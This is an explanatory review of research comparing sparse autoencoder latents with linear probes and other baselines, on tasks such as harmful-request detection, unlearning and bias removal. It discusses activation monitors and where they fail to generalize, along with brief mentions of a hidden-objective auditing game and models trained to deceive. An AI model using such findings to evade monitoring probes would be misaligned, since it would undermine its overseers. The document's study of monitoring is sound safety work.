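The closest comparison to an ordinary linear probe used models that play board games. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small language models, one trained only on lists of chess moves and the other only on lists of Othello moves. Earlier work had shown that a linear probe could recover the positions of the pieces from such a model's activations. Board games are a convenient test because a statement such as "there is a knight on f3" is either true or false, and a computer can label any number of board positions.

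The researchers trained over 500 dictionaries for each game and scored them on every combination of piece and square, 768 in chess and 128 in Othello. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of a detector's positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it detects). Coverage averages the F1 scores of the best single latent for each combination. Reconstruction uses latents together, predicting a piece on a square whenever any latent that is at least 95% precise for that combination is active.

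| Score | Linear probe | Dictionary, trained model | Dictionary, model with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The last column shows that the dictionaries found real structure, since they did very badly on a model that had learned nothing. But every setting had much lower coverage than the probe, even though the researchers used the labels to pick the best latent for each fact.

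Coverage is much lower than reconstruction because it scores latents one at a time, while reconstruction combines them. Suppose four latents each detect a knight on f3 in a different quarter of the positions where there is one, with no false positives. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is $2 \times 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4$. Together they detect the knight in every such position, so their combined F1 is 1. A dictionary can therefore hold most of the information about the board without having one latent for each fact, which is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor or edit a particular fact through its latent.

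Karvonen and colleagues concluded that dictionaries do not capture all the information in the model's activations, but they mainly wanted to compare dictionaries with one another. Their new scores showed that larger dictionaries were better where the usual proxy metrics showed no difference, and also supported the paper's new training method. They acknowledged that they had not tested whether latents were useful for any further task.

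The metrics used to score dictionaries need checking too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin audited SAEBench, by then the standard evaluation suite, partly with artificial data that had known answers. Two of its metrics failed badly enough that Chanin advises against using them, and the others were noisier than researchers had assumed. The board-game scores had an advantage because anyone could check the right answers against the rules of the game.

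### Removing hazardous knowledge

The fifth study, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (October 2024), tested sparse autoencoders on a safety task, removing hazardous biological knowledge from small Gemma models. Farrell, Lau and Conmy measured this knowledge with a multiple-choice benchmark and compared the sparse autoencoders with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), an established method that fine-tunes the model's weights.

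Setting relevant latents to zero had no useful effect, so Farrell and colleagues set them to negative values instead. Doing this to 10 or 20 latents in one of the Gemma Scope dictionaries lowered the benchmark score about as much as RMU did. It did more damage than RMU to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but less to its prediction of ordinary web text. The researchers gave more weight to the damage on unrelated subjects, and concluded that either the dictionaries or the way of editing with them would have to improve a great deal.

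They did not compare latents with the simple baseline, a steering vector built from related and unrelated prompts, but suggested doing so in future work. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* responded to the result in March 2025 and defended the approach.

### Why five results changed so little

In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of two negative results, one from Chaudhary and Geiger and one from Farrell and colleagues. They listed RAVEL among the benchmarks, not among the negative results, although Chaudhary and Geiger had used the same test.

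Makelov and colleagues' paper was not one of the two either, although Neel Nanda co-wrote both that paper and Kantamneni and colleagues' one, so he almost certainly knew about it. More likely, the researchers saw unlearning as a downstream task but not editing names in a sentence. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why one study that swapped facts about cities counted and the other did not. The count comes from a short passage in the introduction, and an appendix contains a fuller survey, so the count reflects the evidence that came to mind as important rather than everything the researchers had read.

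Kantamneni and colleagues listed just as few positive cases, three in all: removing bias from a classifier, finding unwanted features in a model that scores answers, and stopping a model from writing a certain code pattern. Each case studied a single example, and they thought the baselines varied in rigor. In their view, one good result might still have shown that dictionaries were useful.

Model size is a weak explanation for the neglect. GPT-2 small, the game-playing models and the 2-billion-parameter Gemmas were easy to dismiss as toys, but RAVEL used a 7-billion-parameter model, and AxBench attracted far more attention with models of similar size.

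The quality of the dictionaries was a better reason for doubt. Huang and colleagues trained theirs on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity, whereas Gemma Scope later used billions of tokens. Makelov and colleagues said that theirs needed more tuning. The best of the four dictionaries in Chaudhary and Geiger's study was TopK, a recent design that also had a better tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity. They noted that their results seemed to track such improvements. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have expected the next generation of dictionaries to close the gap. That position became harder to defend in the autumn, because Farrell and colleagues used Gemma Scope, the collection that later lost in AxBench.

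Researchers also tended to treat the supervised method as an upper bound rather than a competing tool. Chaudhary and Geiger called DAS a "skyline", and Makelov and colleagues described their supervised dictionary as an ideal reference. If a dictionary scores 0.48 where a probe scores 0.98, someone measuring progress toward that bound would see the dictionary as about halfway there, while someone choosing a tool would see a reason to use the probe. Both interpretations can be right, but only the second would have led a laboratory to reconsider its plans.

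The objection that labels make the comparison unfair is also fairly weak here. Chaudhary and Geiger gave neurons and latents the same labels and used them in the same way, and most of the dictionaries still did worse than the neurons. Karvonen and colleagues used labels to choose latents, so the dictionary benefited from labels too.

How the papers presented these results probably mattered at least as much. RAVEL's abstract presents a benchmark and a new method that does well on it. It doesn't mention sparse autoencoders, whose score is one row in a table. The board-game paper's abstract says that sparse autoencoders had shown significant promise and doesn't mention the linear probes that beat them. Makelov and colleagues reported the failure of control in their abstract, but alongside the finding that the latents were interpretable. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, put the simple baselines'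 win in AxBench's title.

Four of RAVEL's five authors also worked on AxBench, so largely the same group made the same point twice, a year apart, and people remembered the second paper. Unlike RAVEL, AxBench tested steering, a use that Anthropic had just made famous. It used large public dictionaries and included prompting in the comparison, which anyone can try. Readers could understand the result without knowing what an interchange of activations was.

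### What conference acceptance can show

Peer review is another possible explanation for the delay. The argument goes that researchers would have tested probes and prompts sooner if reviewers had insisted on them. Anthropic published its two main papers, *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, without conference review, so they never faced that demand.

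Other central papers did go through peer review. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* for 2024. The paper's main baselines were other unsupervised methods. For 2025, ICLR accepted OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* and chose it for an oral presentation, which only a small share of papers receive. Neither paper compared its dictionaries with a full linear probe.

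These decisions show that a paper could be accepted, and even receive special recognition, without a linear probe. The claim that reviewers' standards were lax remains unproven, because we can't tell from the decisions what the reviewers asked for. A reviewer may have requested a probe and accepted the authors' reason for leaving it out, or may never have thought of it, and the published paper would look the same in both cases.

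Stricter reviewing might not have helped, because reviewers judge whether a paper supports its own claims. A reviewer could fairly have called a comparison with a probe useful but optional for a paper on how readable latents are or how to train large autoencoders. Whether dictionaries were worth training at all was a question for the whole field, and no single paper had to answer it.

Anthropic's unreviewed paper on the Golden Gate Bridge latent included a small comparison with the difference in means, while OpenAI's reviewed paper had no comparable test. Conference review might have made Anthropic tone down some of its wording, as Casper suggested, but there is little sign that it would have led to a better baseline.

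Reviewers also accepted unwelcome comparisons. ICLR 2025, which gave OpenAI's paper an oral, accepted the study by Makelov and colleagues, and the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted AxBench later that year. But Makelov and colleagues had posted their results in May 2024, so anyone who relied on the conference version waited most of a year to see them.

Public discussion was faster, though it didn't always raise the missing comparison. Under *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the forum announcement of Cunningham and colleagues' paper, one exchange was about ICA, the strongest of the unsupervised baselines. An author explained that the team had used less data for ICA because they had found no version that ran on GPUs. The author doubted that more data would help much, because ICA cannot learn more directions than the number of dimensions,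 but acknowledged that it might beat the reported baseline and invited others to try. The exchange was useful and candid, but it was about strengthening an unsupervised baseline.

By May 2024, Casper was publicly asking for broader, practical tests. In *EIS XIII* he wrote that critics had been calling for them for most of a decade, and cited work going back to 2016. He did not think research on dictionaries was misguided, and praised *Sparse Feature Circuits* for showing that they could help on a practical task that hadn't been chosen to favor them. Anyone who followed the wider interpretability literature could therefore have known the case for practical tests, whatever individual reviewers asked for.

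Conference review also has little influence over results that researchers never submit. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that probes had beaten sparse autoencoders in an informal post, because they did not consider the work a good fit for a paper. The post became one of the best-known pieces of evidence in the dispute. Other teams may have obtained similar results earlier and told only their colleagues, but no one can count such cases from the published record.

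## Detecting harmful requests, where linear probes won

Companies that run language models want to detect harmful requests. Anthropic's researchers suggested monitoring as a use for dictionaries in October 2023, but people can label examples of harmful requests, so a linear probe can be trained to detect them too.

Three teams compared sparse autoencoder latents with linear probes between October 2024 and March 2025. Anthropic reported a small advantage for latents on one task, and Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent advantage on 113 tasks. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that latents did worse than a probe on harmful requests unlike those in the training data. Their team then made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

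### What a dictionary could add

A dictionary computes its latents from the activation and nothing else, so any classifier that reads the latents is also a classifier that reads the activation, with an extra step in between. If $y$ is the label, $x$ the activation and $f(x)$ the list of latent values, then

$$I\big(y;\, f(x)\big) \le I(y;\, x),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The encoder can lose information about harmful intent, but it can't add any.

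A reader commenting on Smith and colleagues' post went further and argued that a classifier on latents can learn only some of the rules that a linear probe can. This is true for a single latent, but the ReLU can let a classifier on several latents learn other rules. For example, adding two latents with opposite directions can give $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = |z|$, which is large whenever $z$ is far from zero on either side. No linear probe can compute this, but a small neural network trained on the raw activation could learn the same rule, so the latents still contain no information that the activation lacks.

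A dictionary can offer a better inductive bias, meaning a better preference among the many rules that fit the training examples. With a hundred labelled examples and 3,584 numbers per activation, as in Gemma 2 9B, countless directions perfectly separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones, and most of them rely partly on accidents of those examples. A dictionary has already learned from billions of tokens which directions recur in ordinary text. If harmful intent is one of them, or a simple combination of a few, then a classifier limited to a few latents has a good chance of finding it and is less able to fit the accidents. This should matter most when labels are scarce or unreliable, or when the test data differ from the training data.

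### Anthropic's small advantage

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first of the three comparisons in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), which they asked readers to treat like a colleague's early results at a lab meeting. Their classifiers sorted prompts related to biological weapons into harmful and harmless. The baseline was logistic regression on the raw activations from the middle layer of the same model, a comparison missing from Anthropic's 2023 paper.

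The team trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other datasets. They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose dictionary had about a million latents. They also trained the dictionaries on extra biology text, which improved the results on every dataset but one.

The result depended on how the values for each token were reduced to the single list of numbers per prompt that logistic regression needs. One option is to use only the last token. Another, called max-pooling, is to take each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. With max-pooling, latents did about as well as raw activations or slightly better on the synthetic datasets. Raw activations did slightly better on the one dataset labelled "human", which is probably the closest to real use.

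The gap was largest on a synthetic dataset that the team had translated into other languages and encodings, such as Korean and base64, where latents reached an AUC of 0.96 and raw activations 0.90. The dictionary in this test was trained on a mix labelled as 90% biology, so it was unusually well suited to the subject.

Bricken and colleagues were not sure why the human dataset was different. They noted that max-pooling gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt, which makes overfitting to the synthetic data easier. The synthetic data also contained at least one accidental clue, because instructions about academic formatting appeared mostly in harmless prompts. The classifier had learned to rely on a latent for these instructions. When the researchers removed this latent and retrained the classifier, its scores fell on several synthetic datasets but not on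 the human one, so some of its performance on synthetic data had come from a pattern unrelated to harm.

The team also trained a classifier on the residual, the part of each activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. It did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or the full activation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the dictionary isolates the relevant information. The team suggested, but did not test, that shrinkage might be the reason. When a latent's output is too small, the missing part stays in the residual and still points in the same direction.

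According to the note, latents are easier to inspect than raw activations but make the system considerably more complicated, and raw activations may be preferable when performance matters most.

### 113 datasets and four difficult conditions

Anthropic's advantage came from one subject. Four months later, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether it held on other subjects. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and which sport an athlete plays. Most of the work used Gemma 2 9B and dictionaries from Gemma Scope, and they repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. The International Conference on Machine Learning later accepted the paper.

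For each task, they ranked latents by how much their average value differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to those. The ordinary methods were logistic regression on raw activations, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The last three can learn nonlinear rules, so a latent classifier could not win just because the ReLU makes it nonlinear.

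The researchers called a practitioner's set of methods a "quiver of arrows" and measured what adding latent classifiers to it was worth. If $P$ is the set of ordinary methods and $s$ the latent classifiers, the value of the dictionary is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{best of } P \cup \{s\}\big) - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{best of } P\big),$$

where "best" means best on the validation data. This number can be negative. Suppose the best ordinary method scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on the test, while a latent classifier scores 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner picks the latent classifier and loses 0.02.

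Under normal conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples per task, the procedure chose a latent classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, because a good inductive bias helps little when data are plentiful. They then tried four conditions where it should help.

| Condition | What changed | Result for latents |
|---|---|---|
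| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Different test data | 8 tasks with translated or otherwise altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the quiver can't use them to pick the best method. The team instead compared one latent classifier directly with logistic regression. In the other conditions, the quiver selected latents for up to 40 datasets, so the lack of a gain does not mean that the latents went unused.

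A latent that responds to the phrase "living room" detected it in English with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the test texts, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not activate on the French phrase at all. A latent can have an accurate, readable description and still be narrower than the concept a user wants to detect.

Because latents can be interpreted, the team also tried to fix such problems by filtering out spurious ones. For three tasks that latents handled badly, a language model described the top eight latents, and another ranked them by relevance and marked down those that looked spurious. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on changed data by 0.024 and 0.052 for two of the tasks. These gains were small compared with the original drop, so spurious latents were probably not the main problem.

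### Reading the whole prompt

All these classifiers used only the last token, whereas Anthropic's advantage had depended on max-pooling over the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also tried max-pooling the latents, on 60 randomly chosen datasets. The latents then beat the last-token baseline far more often, but the inequality above no longer applied, because it compares latents and activations at the same tokens. Latents from the whole prompt can contain more information than activations from the last token alone.

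The maximum suits latents much better than raw activations, although taking it for both is the obvious remedy. Anthropic used max-pooled raw activations as its baseline for max-pooled latents, and its note also reports a last-token version. As an invented example, suppose activations have two entries, and a harmful request shows up as the first entry being larger than the second. Prompt A has two tokens with activations $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, so its first token indicates a harmful request. Prompt B has $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 0)$, so neither token does. Taking the maximum of each entry across tokens gives $(2, 2)$ for both prompts, and no classifier can tell them apart from that. A latent that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ has a maximum of 2 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B.

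A better baseline learns which tokens to read. Kantamneni and colleagues used an attention-pooled probe, which gives a prompt with activations $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the score

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_{u=1}^{T} e^{\,q \cdot x_u}} .$$

The vector $v$ works like an ordinary probe, and $q$ sets how much weight each token gets. In the example, setting both to $(1, -1)$ puts 98% of the weight on prompt A's first token and gives a score of about 1.93, compared with 0 for prompt B. For Gemma 2 9B, the two vectors have 7,168 numbers in total, and the method doesn't require training a dictionary.

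| What the latent classifiers read | What the ordinary methods read | Tasks on which latents won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over the prompt | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or whole prompt, chosen on validation data | Last token or whole prompt, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

The apparent advantage fell by more than half, from 19.6% to 8.7%. With at most 60 datasets, that drop is about half a dozen tasks, so its exact size is uncertain. Latents still won on a few tasks. Anthropic's biology task could be one that really suits them, but the data are not public, so Kantamneni and colleagues could not check.

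Bricken and colleagues, who reported the advantage, had suggested in their note that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier. The test of that baseline came four months later. Kantamneni and Engels describe the same pattern in their own work, where promising results for latents kept fading when they looked hard for a strong baseline. This discouraged them because they had wanted the dictionaries to win.

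*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, April 2025) reported a result closer to Anthropic's, which left the question partly open. They worked at OpenAI and used GPT-4o, a much larger model than Gemma 2 9B, with a dictionary of about half a million latents. Experts had labelled 2,610 passages for categories such as harassment and violence. Max-pooled latents detected both better than a last-token probe on raw activations, and max-pooling the raw activations made the probe worse.

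Tillman and Mossing did not try an attention-pooled probe, so their result corresponds to the 19.6% row of the table rather than the last one. They did test a simple alternative that the other studies lacked. They added a question to the end of the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trained a probe on the model's activation at the last token. This prompted probe needed fewer labelled examples than latents and usually generalized better to new kinds of text. Latents generalized worse than even the plain probe in two of four such tests. Tillman and Mossing recommended latents only for people who have plenty of labelled data but lack the compute to run the model again with the extra question.

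### DeepMind's test on unfamiliar requests

Smith and colleagues chose a test they expected to favor dictionaries. A classifier had to recognize harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including prompts from new sources that disguised the intent in new ways. The label depended on what the user wanted, not on whether the model refused.

The team had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which came from different sources. They also altered harmful requests to create difficult harmless examples, such as a prompt that quotes a harmful request but only asks how many words it contains. Some of these alterations appeared only in the out-of-distribution set, so a classifier could not do well there by memorizing them.

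A linear probe on layer 20 detected harmful requests almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. This surprised the DeepMind team, because harmful intent seems like a complicated concept.

A single latent did much worse and could not even fit the training data. A classifier combining between 5 and 20 latents was close to perfect on familiar data, but still clearly worse than the probe on the out-of-distribution set. The researchers had predicted that a few latents would transfer better than a probe using all 3,584 numbers.

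The team considered whether the dictionaries were causing the gap between the latents and the probe. The Gemma Scope dictionaries for the chat model were trained on ordinary web text formatted as user messages, not on real conversations, so they might have missed concepts that matter mainly in chat. The team trained new dictionaries on chat data and also finetuned the existing ones, and the two approaches worked about equally well. Finetuning closed roughly half the gap. Resetting some latents before finetuning, or adding the probe's own prompts to the data, made no significant difference.

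On this task, reading only the token that marks the end of the user's message worked almost as well as max-pooling, perhaps because information about the request is concentrated at that token. This may explain why Anthropic's result did not hold here.

A last experiment separates two possible causes. A classifier on a few latents can fail because the dictionary has lost information or because the right latents are not among the chosen few. To test the first possibility, the team trained an ordinary probe on the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Such a probe computes

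$$w \cdot \hat{x} + b = (w \cdot b_d + b) + \sum_i (w \cdot d_i)\, f_i(x),$$

so it draws on every active latent at once. Any remaining loss comes from the dictionary itself and not from the limit on the number of latents.

AUC fell by at most 0.0024 on familiar data, but on the out-of-distribution set it fell by 0.048 with the original dictionaries and 0.039 with the finetuned ones. The probe on the original activation scored a harmless prompt above a harmful one in at most about one pair in a thousand, and a drop of 0.048 raises this to about one pair in twenty. The dictionaries had discarded information that mattered much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

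### Why the expected advantage did not appear

Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the dictionary would have a latent or small group of latents for each. If so, a classifier limited to a few latents would detect those concepts, while a dense probe could also learn many weak patterns that happened to correlate with harm in the training data. Both methods had enough data to avoid learning random noise, so the experiment tested whether they relied more on the real signal than on these misleading patterns.

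In hindsight the team was less sure of this argument. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of features. People who write labelling rules disagree about it, and even a perfect dictionary might need many latents to represent it. Or the concept may be simple, but the dictionary learned its parts badly or missed some of them. The dictionary may also represent misleading patterns as clearly as real ones, in which case sparsity gives no reason to prefer the real ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. If harmful intent is not a simple combination, that would be a problem for the method itself, while better training might fix badly learned or missing parts.

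A later study puts most of the blame on training. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, start from the point that a concept can be linearly encoded without being linearly readable. Suppose a model has $d = 10^6$ concepts, of which $k = 100$ are active at once. Leaving out constant factors, a nonlinear method that exploits sparsity needs about

$$k \ln\frac{d}{k} = 100 \times \ln 10^4 \approx 920$$

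dimensions to recover the active concepts. A linear method needs about

$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k} \ln\frac{d}{k} \approx 20{,}000 .$$

A typical model has around 4,000, which is enough for the first but not the second. So in principle, linear probes can fail where a good sparse method succeeds, especially on new combinations of concepts.

Sparse autoencoders did not provide this benefit in their experiments because the learned directions were substantially wrong. Computing the latents from the same directions with a slower, more exact procedure did not close the gap, but that procedure worked almost perfectly on artificial data when given the true directions. With directions learned by a classical algorithm, the procedure also beat probing the raw activations on Pythia-70M and beat standard dictionaries on all eight datasets for Gemma 2 2B. But neither way of learning directions worked when the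 number of concepts was large. The theory is a reason to keep looking for better dictionaries, but not to choose the existing ones over a probe.

### Latents as a check on the data

All three teams found latents useful for spotting flaws in their datasets. At DeepMind, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the data and found that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. They also found differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before the final comparison.

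The linear probe got its near-perfect score after training on data that the dictionary's latents had helped to clean. Without the clean-up, it would presumably have learned the same accidental clues and might then have done worse on the out-of-distribution set. The dictionary does not deserve all the credit, though, because Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found the problems without it, given more time.

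Kantamneni and colleagues give some support to that view. In a dataset of text by people and by ChatGPT, a sparse autoencoder latent for punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that its strongest activations were also mainly on punctuation, so the flaw in the dataset could be found without the autoencoder.

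They had a similar experience with CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent's predictions differed from the labels, seemingly for good reason, and a vote among three language models later marked 25% of a sample as mislabelled. An ordinary probe could also find many of these sentences, but its predictions on them matched the corrected labels considerably less often than the latent's did. The latent's narrowness helped in this case because it kept the latent from fitting the wrong labels.

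The dictionary still has some practical advantages here. Its latents often already have descriptions on Neuronpedia, and different latents can reveal independent flaws. A probe gives only one direction, so reading its strongest examples may not reveal a misleading pattern that is only the second or third most important.

### What the negative result counts against

Smith and colleagues concluded that dictionaries were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They still hoped dictionaries would help investigate puzzling model behavior. They wanted future work to study the method's known faults rather than keep improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The team planned to move to other topics, including models deliberately trained to deceive and the differences between models, but did not commit to abandoning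 dictionaries.

Samuel Marks, who led the work on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected to part of this reasoning in a public exchange with Neel Nanda, the head of the DeepMind team. He thought that even a perfect dictionary might not make classifiers on a few latents generalize much better than dense probes. The experiment tested a claim about interpretability in general, that classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, and Marks thought the arguments for this claim had been fairly weak from the start. He welcomed the experiments but thought it was a mistake to present them as showing the limits of sparse autoencoders in particular.

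Nanda replied that this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. Several attempts at practical tasks, including unlearning, had failed, and AxBench had found dictionaries weak at steering. Researchers had also found many faults in the dictionaries, such as missing concepts and latents that often stay inactive when their concept is present. The few successes seemed narrow, or were about discovery. He acknowledged that his team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved, but he thought a method justified by its usefulness should work on a task as important as detecting harmful intent. He would have been satisfied with a close second place, but he took a large gap as a sign that the dictionary had not found the right concepts.

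Marks accepted much of this but argued that some of the results counted against interpretability as a whole. Poor reconstruction is a fault of dictionaries, but if an ordinary method does a job better, the job needed less interpretability than people thought. He counted linear probes as ordinary methods when people use them only as classifiers and never examine the direction they learn. Arthur Conmy, one of the DeepMind researchers, mostly agreed and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general, but still thought dictionaries had achieved little for the effort spent on them.

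Marks is right about the classifiers limited to a few latents, since the limit could explain their failure as easily as the dictionary could. But his objection doesn't apply to the probe on reconstructions, which had no such limit and still lost accuracy on unfamiliar requests, or to the "living room" latent, which was narrower than the concept in the text. These two results are evidence about dictionaries specifically, but they are more modest than the headline comparison and would not by themselves justify a change of strategy. This fits Nanda's account of how he reached his view.

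Marks did think it would be fair to test classifiers in which people use their understanding of latents to decide which to keep or remove. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small version of this in their pruning experiment, with language models making the judgments. Pruning helped on two of three tasks, but not by enough, and the experiment provides too little evidence to settle the matter.

Marks later proposed a general standard in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*: researchers should show that their methods beat alternatives from outside interpretability "in a fair fight", where both sides get the same materials. The task can be artificial, as long as no other method can do it as well. Detecting harmful intent was a poor choice of task by this standard, because anyone with good labels can train a probe to do it. Marks saw most of interpretability's value in cases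 where no available data isolate what people are worried about.

### How far the probe's win extends

The DeepMind result does not show that probes detect harm reliably on every dataset. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on several open models, using one harmless and one harmful dataset at a time. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but on two unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts it never exceeded 44% and was zero in one case.

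A classifier based on counts of words and short phrases, which uses no activations, scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar data. That suggests the probes may have learned similar surface patterns. The probes still flagged most prompts when the researchers kept the sentence structure but replaced the harmful content with something innocent, such as changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread.

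These findings conflict less than they appear to. DeepMind used more varied training data and had removed some of the misleading patterns. The studies also used different metrics. If a probe's scores on a new dataset all fall by the same amount, the AUC stays the same because it depends only on their ranking, but a threshold set on the old data may miss every harmful prompt. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, which is closer to what matters for a working monitor.

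Some recent evidence also suggests that a few well-chosen units can generalize better than a dense probe. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) describes classifiers that predict whether a model needs to call an outside tool. With 900 training prompts, a classifier using 151 inputs derived from neurons reached an AUC of 0.934 on new prompts, while a dense probe with 94,720 inputs reached 0.880. The dense probe had fitted its training data almost perfectly, a typical sign of overfitting. Sparsity may not be the only reason for the gap, because the two classifiers read different parts of the model. The smaller classifier achieved its advantage without a dictionary.

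Probes are now used in practice as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that they can detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and with less compute than text classifiers. It lists sparse autoencoders as one way to improve a probe, alongside attention and moving averages over tokens.

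## Removing gender bias and finding a hidden objective, where simpler methods also worked

The tests on harmful requests came with thousands of labelled examples, the setting where linear probes are strongest. Samuel Marks and his collaborators looked for uses of dictionaries where such labels are missing. In March 2024, *Sparse Feature Circuits* described a way to remove a gender shortcut from a classifier without any data that separates gender from the right answer. A year later, a group led by Marks published a game in which auditors search a model for a hidden objective. Dictionaries helped in both cases, but so did simpler methods. Deleting gendered words from the text helped remove the shortcut, and searching the training data by meaning helped find the objective.

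### A classifier that learned gender

The experiment used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The researchers trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses. In the training set every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

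Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), begins by finding the latents that the classifier relies on. If $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$, the effect of switching off a latent with value $a$ is

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\ln C(y \mid x).$$

For example, if switching a latent off lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect is $\ln(0.9/0.6) \approx 0.41$. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents, and the model needed several dictionaries per layer, so measuring every effect directly would have taken too long. The researchers instead estimated the effects from gradients, which show how $m$ responds to small changes in many latents at once. They kept the 67 latents with the largest effects.

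Next, a person reads the texts on which each latent is most active, looks at the words it promotes, and decides whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including latents that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set those 55 to zero. In an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same biased biographies with those latents still set to zero.

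The scores below are percentages on the balanced set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
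| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 latents off, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The first two columns are enough to calculate the classifier's accuracy separately for people who matched the training pattern and people who didn't. Let $p$ be its accuracy at predicting profession for male professors and female nurses, and $q$ its accuracy for female professors and male nurses. Overall profession accuracy is $(p+q)/2$. Gender accuracy is $(p + 1 - q)/2$, because a correct profession prediction for a female professor or male nurse counts as a wrong gender prediction. The original classifier has $p = 99.3\%$ and $q = 24.5\%$. With SHIFT and retraining, $p$ falls to 95.1% and $q$ rises to 91.1%.

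In the paper, SHIFT did clearly better than a concept bottleneck, a classifier whose only inputs are an activation's similarities to a set of concept vectors. The researchers also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they picked the 55 neurons to switch off using the balanced labels, which SHIFT does not use, they did much worse than SHIFT with latents. This result favored latents over neurons, and Kantamneni and colleagues later listed it among their three positive cases.

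### Deleting the words instead

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a forum post from March 2025, tried a method that needs no dictionary. The method deletes pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then trains an ordinary linear probe on the biased set. The probe classified 93.7% of the balanced set correctly.

| Removed | Profession | Worst group |
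|---|---|---|
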